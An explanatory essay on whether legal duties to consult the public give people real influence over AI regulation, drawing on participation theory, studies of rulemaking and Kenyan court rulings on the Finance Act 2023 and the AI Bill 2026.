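# Can Legally Required Public Participation Give People Real Influence over AI Rules?

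## What a duty to consult requires and how influence can be told from procedure

Public participation in rulemaking means that people outside government take part in making the rules that will bind them, usually by sending written comments or speaking at a hearing. Many countries require it by law. A duty to consult is a legal obligation to involve the public before making a rule, and courts can enforce it at least in part. If a legislature or agency neglects the duty, a judge may declare the rule invalid, even if its content is sensible. Governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) under such duties, but it is hard to establish whether the duties give people any influence over those rules or only give officials one more step to complete.

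A judge can check fairly easily that a ministry published a draft, took comments for thirty days and held the hearings it had announced, because all of that leaves documents. A change of mind leaves less evidence, and a ministry that had settled everything beforehand can produce the same notices and attendance lists as one that was still listening. Ghai (2025) warns in *How can Kenya move to a better system of public participation?* that participation must not become "some sort of box-ticking formality". Box-ticking is consultation that meets the formal requirements but could not have changed the decision.

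### Where the duty comes from

A constitution is the strongest source of a duty to consult. The constitutions of Kenya and South Africa require legislatures to involve the public, so courts there can strike down an act of parliament that breaches this duty, and parliament cannot remove the duty by passing an ordinary law.

A duty set by statute is less binding. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and consider them before finalising it, a procedure known as notice-and-comment. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) explains that courts can then review whether the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record in making the final rule. But the act does not bind Congress, which could narrow it by an ordinary vote.

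States also accept duties by treaty. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 obliges its parties to give the public a say in environmental decisions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has a much weaker clause on public discussion of important questions about the technology. How far a citizen can rely on either in court depends on domestic law. Finally, an authority can bind itself by a promise. In 2007 the High Court in London ruled against the British government's decision to support new nuclear power stations, because ministers had made the decision without holding the full public consultation they had promised.

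Whatever its source, the duty entitles people to be heard but not to get the outcome they want. An authority that loses in court can usually hold a better consultation and adopt the same rule again.

A voluntary exercise doesn't give people even the right to be heard. A ministry that issues an open call for comment, or a company that surveys the public about how its chatbot should behave, chooses the participants, questions and timing, and may set aside the answers without explanation. An organiser who wanted advice may well take more of it than an agency complying with a statute, but people have no remedy if the organiser stops taking their advice.

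### Ladders and levels

The standard vocabulary for how much power participants hold dates from the American urban programmes of the 1960s. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the practices in those programmes into eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" participants, which Arnstein did not count as participation. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, citizens can hear, then speak, then advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these rungs tokenism. Only the top three give citizens power over decisions: partnership, where they negotiate with officials; delegated power, where they hold a majority of the seats; and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

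Consultation is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. She objects that it doesn't assure people that officials will use what they hear. At one meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a grant proposal that residents had not helped draft, asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, and called this participation in planning.

Practitioners more often use a milder scale, the spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation, or IAP2. In the version that IAP2 (2018) published, each level pairs a goal with a promise:

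| Level | Goal | Promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, alternatives or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout the process | To reflect concerns directly in the alternatives, and report how input influenced the decision |
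| Collaborate | Act as partners in every part of the decision | To build advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

A duty to consult normally corresponds to the "Consult" level of IAP2's chart, one version of which lists public comment and public meetings as typical techniques for that level. The legal duty may require less than "Consult" does, because that level includes a promise to report how input influenced the decision. Such a promise amounts to a duty to give reasons, under which the authority must explain why it accepted or rejected what people proposed, and not every duty to consult includes one.

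The scale may soon change. IAP2 (2026) asked practitioners to comment on a proposed revision. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post by a consultant who took part in the discussions, the proposal drops "Inform" as a level because one-way communication gives nobody influence. The proposal also renames "Consult" as "Providing Input" because the older word carries legal weight in many countries.

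Both scales grade what an authority offers in advance, which is a poor guide to what then happens. Arnstein's examples from New Haven and Denver are both on the consultation rung, but in Denver consultation changed the plan. Planners there had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

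### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence is a change in the content of a rule that would not have happened without the public's input. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making*, a methods paper, proposes much the same test, which is whether the decision would have occurred without the participation process. Researchers cannot observe the rule a ministry would have written without consulting anyone, so they have to reconstruct it from earlier drafts, party programmes, minutes and interviews.

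Suppose, for example, that a ministry publishes a draft rule on AI in hiring, and the public makes 100 distinct requests. The final rule matches 30 of them, and the ministry announces that it adopted 30 percent of what people asked for. Then a journalist obtains the ministry's unpublished plan from before the consultation and finds that it already included 20 of those 30. So at most 10 of the requests influenced the rule.

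It is "at most" because the ministry might have arrived at some of the 10 by itself, or heard them from an employers' federation in a private meeting. The upper limit also holds only if the ministry would have stuck to its plan without the comments. If officials were wavering over some of the 20 and the comments persuaded them to keep to the plan, the comments made a difference there too, and comparing the texts would not reveal it.

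It also matters who asked for those 10 changes. Suppose that companies selling screening software asked for eight, each of which shortened the list of tools the rule covers, and that job applicants asked for two, a notice to candidates and a longer deadline for complaints. The total is the same as if applicants had won all 10. A count of changes therefore needs to be accompanied by who asked for each one and some indication of its importance, since a single exemption can matter more than nine clearer definitions.

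Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, ran into the same problem in real documents. In 2017 a panel of 40 Brussels residents, chosen by lottery, put forward 74 ideas for the region's mobility plan. The first version of the plan matched 48 of them, wholly or in part. Vrydagh then checked these 48 against the government's coalition agreement and the minister's party programme, and found that only 13 were new. The plan adopted seven of those fully and six partly. Even 13 may overstate the panel's influence, because the officials who drafted the plan had published no agenda of their own to compare with, and in interviews they could not remember learning new ideas from the panel.

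US federal rulemaking offers far more data but presents the same difficulty. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback, sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a public comment with a provision in a final rule. In 13.8 percent of pairs the agency had adopted specific wording from the comment, and in another 15.8 percent it had addressed the concern in its own words. A language model classified the pairs, and a human check confirmed 80 percent of the wording matches. The sample included only provisions the agency had changed or added, so the share across all comments is probably lower.

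Agencies also revise many provisions that nobody commented on. Fan and Yao divided 29 environmental rulemakings into 12,243 obligations (such as a threshold, a deadline or a reporting duty) and compared the proposed and final version of each. Agencies revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to rely on, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Because agencies revised about half of the obligations that drew few or no comments, a change after a consultation is weak evidence that the consultation caused it.

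### Five questions

No single document settles the counterfactual, but five questions narrow it down.

1. Who was heard? An open invitation tends to reach people who already follow the subject, and a hearing in the capital reaches those who can travel there.
2. Was the decision still open? If officials had already chosen, nothing that people said could have had influence, and the remaining questions lose much of their point.
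3. What changed, and for whom? This is the test from the hiring example: subtract what the authority already planned, then see whose requests remain.
4. Did the authority give reasons? Reasons allow outsiders to check whether officials understood a proposal and why they turned it down.
5. What followed if the authority ignored the input? The answer may be a court order, a political cost or nothing at all.

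An agency can give many reasons in response to public comments without being influenced by them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If so, judicial review has some value because it makes agencies answer the public, but they write those answers partly for judges.

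### Whether a hearing has value when nothing changes

Influence may be too narrow a standard for judging consultation. People can reasonably want a hearing even when they lose, because officials who must listen and explain themselves treat them as more than people to be managed. A hearing also tells people what is coming while they can still organise, vote or sue. Ghai adds that people resist a law less when they understand it, and that officials who have to explain a measure in public are likely to think harder about it first.

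The Brussels panel gives this argument some support, since it may have done more to help the plan survive than to change its wording. Officials told Vrydagh that the panel had been a "godsend", although it taught them nothing new. Critics had been attacking the transport administration, and the plan took a clear position against cars. The panel let officials show that ordinary residents wanted something very similar, and the plan got through the government without much trouble.

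The officials in Brussels valued participation for the political cover it gave them. Residents there did agree with the plan, but participation can provide the same cover when they don't. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit, and participants tend to notice this. Roos (2026), in *It is a sham process with participation*, interviewed 75 residents about municipal planning in the Norwegian Arctic and identified ten forms of participation. Only two gave citizens a chance to influence decisions, and then only on matters less relevant to sustainability, the planning's intended goal. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a figure that, on average across the countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, only 32 percent of people think it likely that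 their government would adopt opinions from a public consultation.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the decision was still open when the public was consulted. Someone who argued her case to officials who could have agreed with her has had a fair hearing, even if she lost. If they had already decided, she may have learned something, but she did not get a meaningful hearing, and the officials can now cite her attendance in support of the rule.

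### Why AI rules are a hard test

AI makes the duty to consult harder to meet. Useful comments require technical knowledge that few people have. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which some 73 percent understood what AI is but knew less about specific applications, which are what rules are mostly about. Officials also struggle, and they tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI and so have a stake in how the government regulates it.

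AI also changes faster than evidence about its effects accumulates, and often faster than governments can make rules. By the time a ministry has drafted a rule, taken comments and answered them, the systems it had in mind may be out of use. That gives a government in a hurry a motive to shorten the consultation, or to move the detail into guidance that the duty to consult may not cover.

Companies know far more about their AI systems than outside commenters do. One worry is "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of complex material. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found little. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups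 supplied more research and legal sources. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure counts references to sources, so it misses companies' real advantage, which is their unpublished knowledge of their own products.

The same data show that members of the public commented in large numbers, but mostly with short statements. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and set aside the 10,452 that were under two pages, as unlikely to contain much substance. Individuals had written about four-fifths of those. Former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, however, have said in a survey that they value data and technical recommendations. Short statements can still contain knowledge that experts lack, as in Denver, where residents knew what the shops were for because they used them every week. Such knowledge is harder to gain about AI, since a job applicant rejected by a screening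 program may never learn that a program read the application.

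## Kenya's courts and the constitutional duty to involve the public

Kenyan judges have struck down national statutes, a county's tax law and, in September 2026, the sale of a government shareholding, wholly or partly because officials had not properly involved the public. Two articles of Kenya's 2010 constitution give them the power to do so.

Article 10(2)(a) of Kenya's constitution lists "participation of the people" among the national values, which bind every state body and official, and anyone else who makes law or public policy. Article 118(1)(b) is narrower and requires Parliament to "facilitate public participation and involvement" in its legislative and other business. A ministry drafting an AI strategy or a regulator writing AI rules therefore falls under Article 10 even when no bill is before Parliament. Neither article defines participation, sets a minimum time for comments or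 specifies what officials must do with the comments they receive, so judges have had to work that out case by case.

### Participation that is "real and not illusory"

In an early case, a High Court judge struck down a finance act that the assembly of Kiambu, a county next to Nairobi, had passed in 2013. The judge wrote that an assembly could not just tweet about a bill and "leave it to those who care to scavenge for it". It had to go where people already gathered or listened, such as churches, mosques, public meetings and local-language radio.

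The Supreme Court set out its own principles in a dispute over tobacco regulations. The 2014 regulations charged tobacco manufacturers and importers 2 percent of the value of their products each year and limited the industry's contact with officials. British American Tobacco sued, complaining that the health ministry had not replied to its written comments and that officials had made up their minds before they consulted anyone. In the judgment, published by Kenya Law (2019), the court held that citizens can sue over the values in Article 10, and that participation "must be real and not illusory" and must not be "a cosmetic or a public relations act". Officials have to give reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to respond, explain the subject before they ask for opinions, and allow "balanced influence from the public in general". They can't use the lack of a statute on how to consult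 the public as an excuse. But written submissions may be enough without hearings, and a process does not fail just because one person was not heard.

The company still lost on this point. The lower courts had found the ministry's meetings, discussions and correspondence with stakeholders adequate, and the Supreme Court treated that as a question of fact that it would not reopen. The Supreme Court's list of principles included nothing about replying to people.

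Musumba's *Public Participation in Kenya* (2022) describes how the case law changed the way officials work. Parliamentary committees began to require a log of the public participation that preceded a bill, partly because courts had struck down earlier laws. Ministries and counties drew up their own templates.

Musumba doubted that judges could apply their own tests consistently. That year the Supreme Court had split four to three over whether the sponsors of a large package of constitutional amendments had involved the public. Two of the four judges in the majority thought the question premature, so only the other two had weighed the evidence and found enough participation. Even those two rejected a schedule of new constituencies that the sponsors had added later without consulting anyone.

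### Aura: the High Court asks for reasons

In October 2023 Kenya's Parliament passed three health laws. One created a compulsory health insurance scheme, one dealt with primary care, and the third, the Digital Health Act, set up an agency and a national system for health information. On 12 July 2024 three High Court judges declared all three laws unconstitutional in *Aura v Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health & 11 others* (2024).

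The consultation had been poor at nearly every stage. The public had 14 days to send comments on three highly technical bills. The National Assembly, the lower house, cut the publication period for two of the bills from 14 days to six for one and three for the other. The Senate's advertisements, in print the judges called barely legible, then left one clear working day for comments on the primary care bill and two for the others. Parliament cited a meeting in Mombasa, but only the health ministry and the body representing county governors had taken part. The government produced no evidence that any ordinary member of the public had commented.

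The judges then listed the minimum requirements for participation. Most followed the Supreme Court's 2019 principles, but the judges added that officials must consider the public's views and state why they reject any of them. The judges reasoned that participation would otherwise become the cosmetic exercise that the Supreme Court had ruled out. The new requirement mattered little in this case because the process had failed well before anyone could have replied to a comment.

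The court ruled that Parliament could keep the laws if it consulted the public properly and amended the offending provisions. The Court of Appeal suspended the judgment in September 2024 while it considered an appeal, and the government began moving patients to the new insurance scheme.

### The Finance Act 2023 in three courts

The Finance Act 2023 was a better test of the duty to give reasons because its hearings had gone reasonably well. Kenya passes a finance act every year to change its taxes. The 2023 act amended 12 laws, doubled value-added tax on fuel to 16 percent and introduced a housing levy on people in formal employment. The government published the bill on 28 April, Parliament advertised for comments on 7 and 8 May, a committee reported on 13 June and the president signed the act on 26 June. Eleven groups of petitioners challenged it in court.

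In November 2023 the High Court ruled that Parliament had consulted enough. It found no express duty to give written reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals, but thought it "desirable" for committees to do so. The petitioners wanted a binding duty, and the National Assembly appealed against the court's view that giving reasons was "desirable".

Kenya's Court of Appeal went much further in *National Assembly & another v Okoiti & 55 others* (2024). The judges had "no doubt" that a range of people had been able to present their views. But Article 10 also lists transparency and accountability, and accountability means that officials explain how they have used their power. So Parliament must tell people why it set their views aside or preferred somebody else's. The judges wrote that it would be "strange indeed" if the principles of participation applied while the public was speaking but not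 when officials made their decision. In support, they cited Albie Sachs's dissent in a case before South Africa's Constitutional Court, which argued that a legislature owed a community an explanation for abandoning what it had led people to expect.

On 31 July 2024 the court declared the entire act void on several grounds, including the missing reasons. Oraro's *The Finance Act 2023 is Constitutional* (2024), a law firm's analysis, lists two others: new sections that the public had never seen and a defect in the budget process.

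The government went to the Supreme Court. On 30 August the judges admitted Gautam Bhatia, a constitutional lawyer from India, as amicus curiae, an outside expert who helps the court without taking a side. The court's ruling in *Cabinet Secretary for the National Treasury and Planning v Okiya Omtatah Okoiti* allowed him to file a written brief but not to argue orally. He proposed to address whether state bodies must give reasons when they reject the public's suggestions, and whether Parliament must consult again after it substantially amends a bill.

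According to The Star's *The year that Kenyans witnessed many cases over public participation* (2024), lawyers for two youth groups, Siasa Place and Tribeless Youth, told the court that Parliament had considered only four of the groups' 58 submissions and had marked two as rejected without explanation. Lawyers for the government replied that no law required Parliament to explain its rejections.

On 29 October the Supreme Court restored most of the act. Article 47(2) of the constitution gives people a right to written reasons when administrative action harms their rights. The court held that making law is not administrative action, so the article does not require Parliament to give reasons, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's media summary, *Cabinet Secretary for the National Treasury and Planning vs. Okiya Omtatah Okoiti* (2024). The Court of Appeal had relied on Article 10, but the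 Supreme Court treated that article's values as "optimizing commands", Afriwise's *Finally, Some White Smoke* reports. Officials must pursue such values as well as they can, but may choose the means.

The court still left Parliament with a weaker obligation: "as a matter of good practice", it "must" have reasonable measures for considering what people send in. The finance committee's report satisfied the judges. In the Katiba Institute's *Public participation in law-making*, Ghai quotes them describing it as "a whopping 235 pages" on the views of 161 people and organisations.

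That comes to about a page and a half each, which is more than many consultations offer. What the youth groups said could still be true, because a committee can answer 161 submitters and pass over most of what any one of them proposed. Kamotho Waiganjo, an advocate who defended the ruling, thinks that is acceptable. In *Court's take on housing tax has impact on public participation* (2024), he reads the judges as saying that Parliament must explain itself but may answer by theme, since thousands of comments often make a few similar points. Ghai reads them as finding no constitutional duty to explain at all, and the court's summary fits that reading better.

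The difference may be smaller in practice. The judges found that Parliament had considered people's views based on a document in which a committee responded to them. A committee that published no such response would have no duty to give reasons, but it would have trouble proving that it had considered anything. The ruling also means that the reasons requirement in Aura can't bind Parliament, whatever happens to the rest of that judgment.

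### Amendments that the public never saw

The National Assembly had added or changed 21 sections of the finance bill after the hearings. The Court of Appeal struck down all 21 because nobody had consulted the public about them. The Supreme Court found that two of the changes were minor and 19 were substantive. It held that Parliament need not consult again on a substantive change that came out of the consultation, particularly in a finance bill, which has to pass within about two months. By Waiganjo's account, the judges traced all 19 to the hearings. Parliament would still have to consult again on a new proposal that did not come out of the consultation.

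The rule is attractive because if every concession to the public required another hearing, a legislature would have a reason to make none, and the process might never end. The finding is also rare evidence that participation can change a law, since 19 substantive provisions changed after the public participated.

A late change to a bill can reflect one participant's influence while denying others the chance to comment. One such change imposed a 25 percent duty on imported cartons, boxes and labels. Twelve pharmaceutical companies, which buy such packaging, complained that the duty had not been in the published bill, but the Supreme Court dismissed their challenge. Whoever proposed it, the duty favours local packaging makers over their customers, who had no opportunity to comment on it.

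A ministry could also use the rule to keep a clause out of public debate, by leaving it out of the bill and getting a friendly organisation to suggest it at the hearing. Waiganjo, who thinks the rule rational, concedes that "knowing Kenya, it is open to abuse". Ghai wants Parliament to change its procedure so that genuinely new material goes back to the public, and asks why people should lose the chance to consider a good idea merely because it came up late.

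### Whether Parliament should have to explain itself

The argument for giving reasons is that without them, outsiders can't tell whether a committee read every submission and rejected most of them or read none. In *Kenya's Emerging Practice on The Right to Public Participation*, Shrivastava (2024) wrote while the appeal was pending that without reasons, even a rigorous and inclusive consultation becomes a tick-box exercise. He saw the lower courts' rule as a minimum safeguard that foreign courts might adopt. Reasons also help groups whose proposals are rejected. A group that learns its proposal would cost too much can submit a cheaper one instead of repeating itself.

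But a judge who can void a law for lack of reasons must eventually decide whether bad reasons are enough. Suppose a committee writes "too expensive" beside a proposal to exempt cooking gas from tax. If the judge accepts that, the duty to give reasons adds little. Otherwise, the judge has to ask how much the exemption would cost and whether the revenue matters more than the price of gas, a judgement that voters elected Parliament to make. A legislature's reasons are also hard to establish, because members may vote for the same clause for different reasons.

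Opponents also fear that public views would gradually become binding. Under the lower courts' rule, as Shrivastava describes it, the state may depart from public opinion only if it gives reasons, which makes public opinion the default. But the people who write in about a tax bill are a small, self-selected part of the public, and many of them represent an industry. *MPs* (Githinji, 2024) reported that majority leader Kimani Ichung'wah complained that some judges had mistaken participation for a referendum. Minority leader Junet Mohamed said, "We don't need to convince the public but to inform them". Informing people is the lowest level on the IAP2 scale, and the judges had required more than that by saying that Parliament must consider what people send in.

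Much of the disagreement is about the remedy. Ghai accepts that good practice calls for feedback, and takes the 235 pages as proof that Parliament can provide it, but asks whether the absence of feedback should "doom the whole Bill". The Court of Appeal had treated it as a defect that could invalidate a year's tax law. A court could instead enforce a duty to explain by ordering a committee to publish its reasons within a few weeks, leaving the law in force meanwhile. Kenyan law already has a similar idea, since the Supreme Court gave guidance in the same case on when judges should suspend an order of invalidity so that Parliament can repair a law. With such a remedy, there would be much less reason to worry about judges taking over tax policy.

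The ruling also leaves unclear what duty a regulator has to involve the public. The Supreme Court exempted Parliament because Parliament makes law, and described administrative action as carrying law out. Regulations fall between the two. Under the test in *Eliud Karanja Matindi v National Assembly & 4 others* (2026), a Supreme Court case about a tax exemption for Japanese contractors, an instrument is legislative if it changes general rules that affect the public at large, and executive if it guides how officials apply existing law and policy. Authorities that make regulations are required by statute to consult the people likely to be affected and prepare an explanatory memorandum. A regulator might therefore be tempted to present demanding AI rules as guidance on existing law to avoid the duty to consult.

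### How judges applied the test in 2026

Courts upheld the Privatisation Act in February 2026 and struck down the Community Groups Registration Act in September. In the newspaper column *Community organising gets boost after ruling on public participation*, Houghton welcomed the September decision as good news for local groups. Rulings on executive and parliamentary actions other than statutes were just as mixed.

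In June the High Court considered the removal of Rigathi Gachagua, the deputy president whom Parliament had impeached in October 2024. The National Assembly had published notices between 2 and 5 October and collected the public's views on 5 October, using a form where people answered yes or no to eleven charges. More than 223,000 people took part. The judges found that Gachagua's right to a fair hearing had been violated, but held that public participation had been adequate because "the door was opened widely, accessibly, and in good faith".

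Miyandazi and Njoroge (2026), in *The Door Was Open, But Was Anyone Let In?*, mainly criticize the court's view that Parliament fulfills its duty by creating an opportunity to take part, and that what people do with it is up to them. The judges cited the Supreme Court's ruling on the Finance Act in support of this view. Miyandazi and Njoroge object that an opportunity is of little use to people who don't know about it or can't get to it. About 0.4 percent of the population took part. A yes-or-no form can count supporters and opponents, but it doesn't let people say that a charge is true but too minor to justify removal.

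In September three High Court judges cancelled the government's sale of a 15 percent stake in Safaricom, the telecoms company, to South Africa's Vodacom. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that they found the state had completed the sale without "reasonable, qualitative and meaningful public participation". They also had concerns about national security and public finance. On 26 November one of the same judges voided seven state departments that President William Ruto had created by executive order, including one for science, research and innovation. allAfrica reports that the government had not shown that it had met the participation requirements or consulted the Public Service Commission.

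The length of notice alone does not easily explain these outcomes. In Aura, notice of one or two working days contributed to the court striking down three statutes, while in the impeachment case three days were enough for a decision that the court called irreversible. Gitonga reported in *Courts put legal threshold of public participation in judgements on trial* that the impeachment ruling had reopened the argument about whether judges apply the standard consistently.

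Several of the cases fit a pattern in which the state tends to win when it has extensive records of consultation. It had 235 pages of responses in the Finance Act case and 223,000 forms in the impeachment case, but could not produce evidence of consultation in Aura and the state departments case. If that is how judges decide, the duty protects people from officials who don't consult, but much less from those who consult thoroughly and ignore the result.

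Mzalendo Trust, a Kenyan group that monitors Parliament, reviewed at least 26 court cases about how laws were made and found that inadequate public participation was the most common failing, allAfrica reported in December 2026. The review covers only disputes that reached a court, so it doesn't measure what share of all laws has the problem. Mzalendo also points out that taxpayers bear the cost when Parliament has to legislate again.

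The number of submissions is also becoming a problem. The Finance Bill 2026 drew more than 100,000. That count is not directly comparable with the 161 people and organisations in the committee's 2023 report, but no committee could answer 100,000 submissions one by one within two months. It would have to group them, and how it did so would determine whose points it addressed.

The Supreme Court had urged Parliament to pass a statute on participation and to let the public see every version of a bill. Earlier attempts to pass such a statute had lapsed. Muthoni (2025) was still reporting the case for one in October 2025, in *Why Parliament must craft law to end disputes on engagement of citizens*, and a Public Participation Bill 2025 is now pending. The Supreme Court did not find a duty to give reasons in the constitution, but Parliament could use the bill to impose that duty on itself. Parliament's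 leaders have had a different aim. Ichung'wah, speaking in favour of a participation statute in 2024, said it would stop courts from striking down so many laws.

### What the protests of 2024 achieved

While the Finance Act 2023 was moving through the courts, Parliament held hearings on the Finance Bill 2024. The finance committee's report opposed taxes on bread and motor vehicles, a position Ichung'wah credited to public feedback. Large street protests still followed, dozens of people died, and the government withdrew the whole bill in June 2024.

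Protesters got the 2024 bill dropped within days, while petitioners failed to overturn the 2023 act in 16 months. The courts left most of the act standing and refused to refund the taxes collected under it. The Court of Appeal briefly voided the act, but by then the 2024 bill had been dropped and the country was due to fall back on the tax measures of 2022, as JURIST's *Kenya Court of Appeal declares Finance Act 2023 unconstitutional* (2024) noted.

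Protest can bring terrible harm, though, and while it could stop the bill, it could not separate the good clauses from the bad. Ichung'wah complained that people had been misled into thinking that a duty on imported nappies and sanitary towels, which manufacturers had requested to protect local production, was a tax on all such goods. He had an interest in saying so, but a hearing is still a better place than a protest to find out whether a clause taxes only imports or all goods, provided that people believe the hearing can change the clause.

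### The five questions in Kenya

The people heard were mostly those who read official notices, along with organisations that had staff to respond to them. Parliament published its impeachment notices in English and Kiswahili, but Miyandazi and Njoroge found no evidence in the judgment that it had used radio in other local languages, which the Kiambu ruling had recommended a decade earlier.

When the public was consulted, the details were often still open, as the 19 substantive changes of 2023 show, but the general approach was usually settled. Ghai observes that the government has already chosen among the possible solutions by the time a bill reaches Parliament, and that people often get about a week to comment. She proposes that ministries consult earlier, on a policy paper that sets out the alternatives.

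The Finance Act is the best-documented case of what changed and for whom. The packaging duty suggests that some of the gains went to some businesses at the expense of others. The Treasury may also have wanted some of the changes before anyone proposed them at the hearings.

In 2023, Parliament gave lengthy reasons for its decisions on some proposals. It has no constitutional duty to do so again, but a committee that expects a lawsuit has good cause to.

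*What followed if the authority ignored the input?* A Kenyan court can void a law or a sale for lack of participation, a stronger remedy than people have in most countries. Courts are far more likely to do so when officials never asked for input than when they asked and ignored it. Ghai also sees a drawback in this remedy. Someone who opposes a bill may decide it is better to skip the hearings and later challenge the law for inadequate participation, so Parliament never hears the objection while it could still act on it.

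## How Kenya's duty has worked on its AI rules

No Kenyan court is known to have struck down an AI rule because officials failed to involve the public, and so far there have been few AI rules to strike down. In December 2026 Kenya had no dedicated AI law, only a national AI strategy, a draft AI policy and a Senate bill that a committee wanted to abandon. The public had a chance to comment on all three. The bill then stalled for reasons that some critics had been giving since March, but it is hard to show that public comments stopped it.

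### The national strategy

The ICT ministry released a draft of the National AI Strategy 2025–2030 for comment in January 2025 and launched the final version that March. Article 10 of the constitution covers such a document, but a strategy sets aims for the government and gives nobody an enforceable right. A borrower turned down by a credit-scoring program could not rely on it in court, even if public comments had shaped it. According to a briefing from the accountancy firm EY, *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework* (2026), the strategy acknowledges that Kenya has no dedicated AI law.

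Any influence on the strategy should be visible in the differences between the January and March versions. As with the Brussels mobility plan, we would have to exclude changes the ministry already intended to make. The roughly two months between versions left time to revise passages, but probably not to reconsider the strategy's direction.

### Senator Nyamu's bill

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 went further, because it would have created crimes and a regulator to investigate them. Its sponsor is Karen Nyamu, a senator nominated by President Ruto's party, the United Democratic Alliance. According to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, she said in a radio interview in March that the bill was not political and would not limit the use of AI. She said she wanted to close gaps in data protection and technology laws that Parliament had passed before anyone foresaw what AI would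 do.

According to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), an AI Commissioner would inspect premises and systems, summon witnesses, impose fines and keep a public register of high-risk systems. The Public Service Commission would put forward three candidates, and the president would appoint one with Parliament's approval. The digest describes the office as independent, but the president could remove the Commissioner for incompetence, among other grounds, if the responsible minister recommended it after an investigation.

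The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Deploying a system with unacceptable risk would be a crime unless regulations made an exception. High-risk systems would be those in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Their providers and users would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, keep datasets and documentation, and make the systems' decisions explainable. A human would have to be able to intervene wherever an automated decision affected someone.

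The maximum penalty for deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment would be a fine of five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The same maximum would apply to distributing harmful deepfakes of people without their consent. Failing to make the required disclosures could bring a fine of one million shillings or six months in prison. If a company broke the law, a director who knew about it and did not exercise due diligence would be guilty too.

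A small Nairobi company that adapted an openly available model to score loan applications would need to document its system in detail, including the data behind it, because finance is on the high-risk list. But it would not have trained the original model and might have no way to find out what data went into it. In *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, published on the Kenyan technology news site Techweez, Ngugi (2026) raised this problem and objected to making it a crime for developers not to produce records they cannot obtain.

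The bill also left many of the rules that would matter most to such a company to regulations that the minister would make later. These would set the detailed criteria for each risk level, the form of the assessments, the procedure for appeals and even the "mechanisms for public participation". Anyone who commented in April 2026 therefore did so without knowing which lending or hiring tools the bill would cover.

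Breaching the Commissioner's ethical guidelines would be a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, if it led to bias, discrimination or harm to individuals. Because of that penalty, there would be a strong case for treating the guidelines as legislation under the Supreme Court's test in the Japanese contractors case, whatever their title. It would be difficult to avoid consulting the public by presenting them as mere advice.

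### Why the committee wanted to stop

The bill had its first reading on 2 April, and the Senate's ICT committee accepted written submissions until 5 May, by email or by hand delivery to Parliament Buildings in Nairobi. The public therefore had at most 33 days to respond. Ngugi considered this short for a law with such wide effects, but it was more than twice the 14 days Parliament had allowed for the three health bills in Aura.

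In October the committee opposed the bill. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young sector. It feared that fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance work would together push local developers out of the market. In December Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy.

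A committee's recommendation is not a vote of the Senate, so "rejects" is too strong a word. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in the monitoring group's bill tracker, listed the bill in August as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. Senators may still disagree with the committee. The bill could also die without a vote, because bills that have not passed by the end of a parliament lapse, and Kenya holds a general election in August 2027.

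The committee's reasons closely resemble what critics had been saying. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a newspaper column published on 25 March, warned that rules meant for billion-dollar companies could also apply to a student with a small coding project. In April, Ngugi made much the same point about start-ups. Both were writing articles, and there is no sign that either sent one to the committee. An outsider would need the submissions and the committee's response to them to attribute the recommendation to public participation, and neither is easy to find. Without them, it is impossible to say how many companies made the developers' complaint, or how many patients, borrowers and workers wrote in support of the bill.

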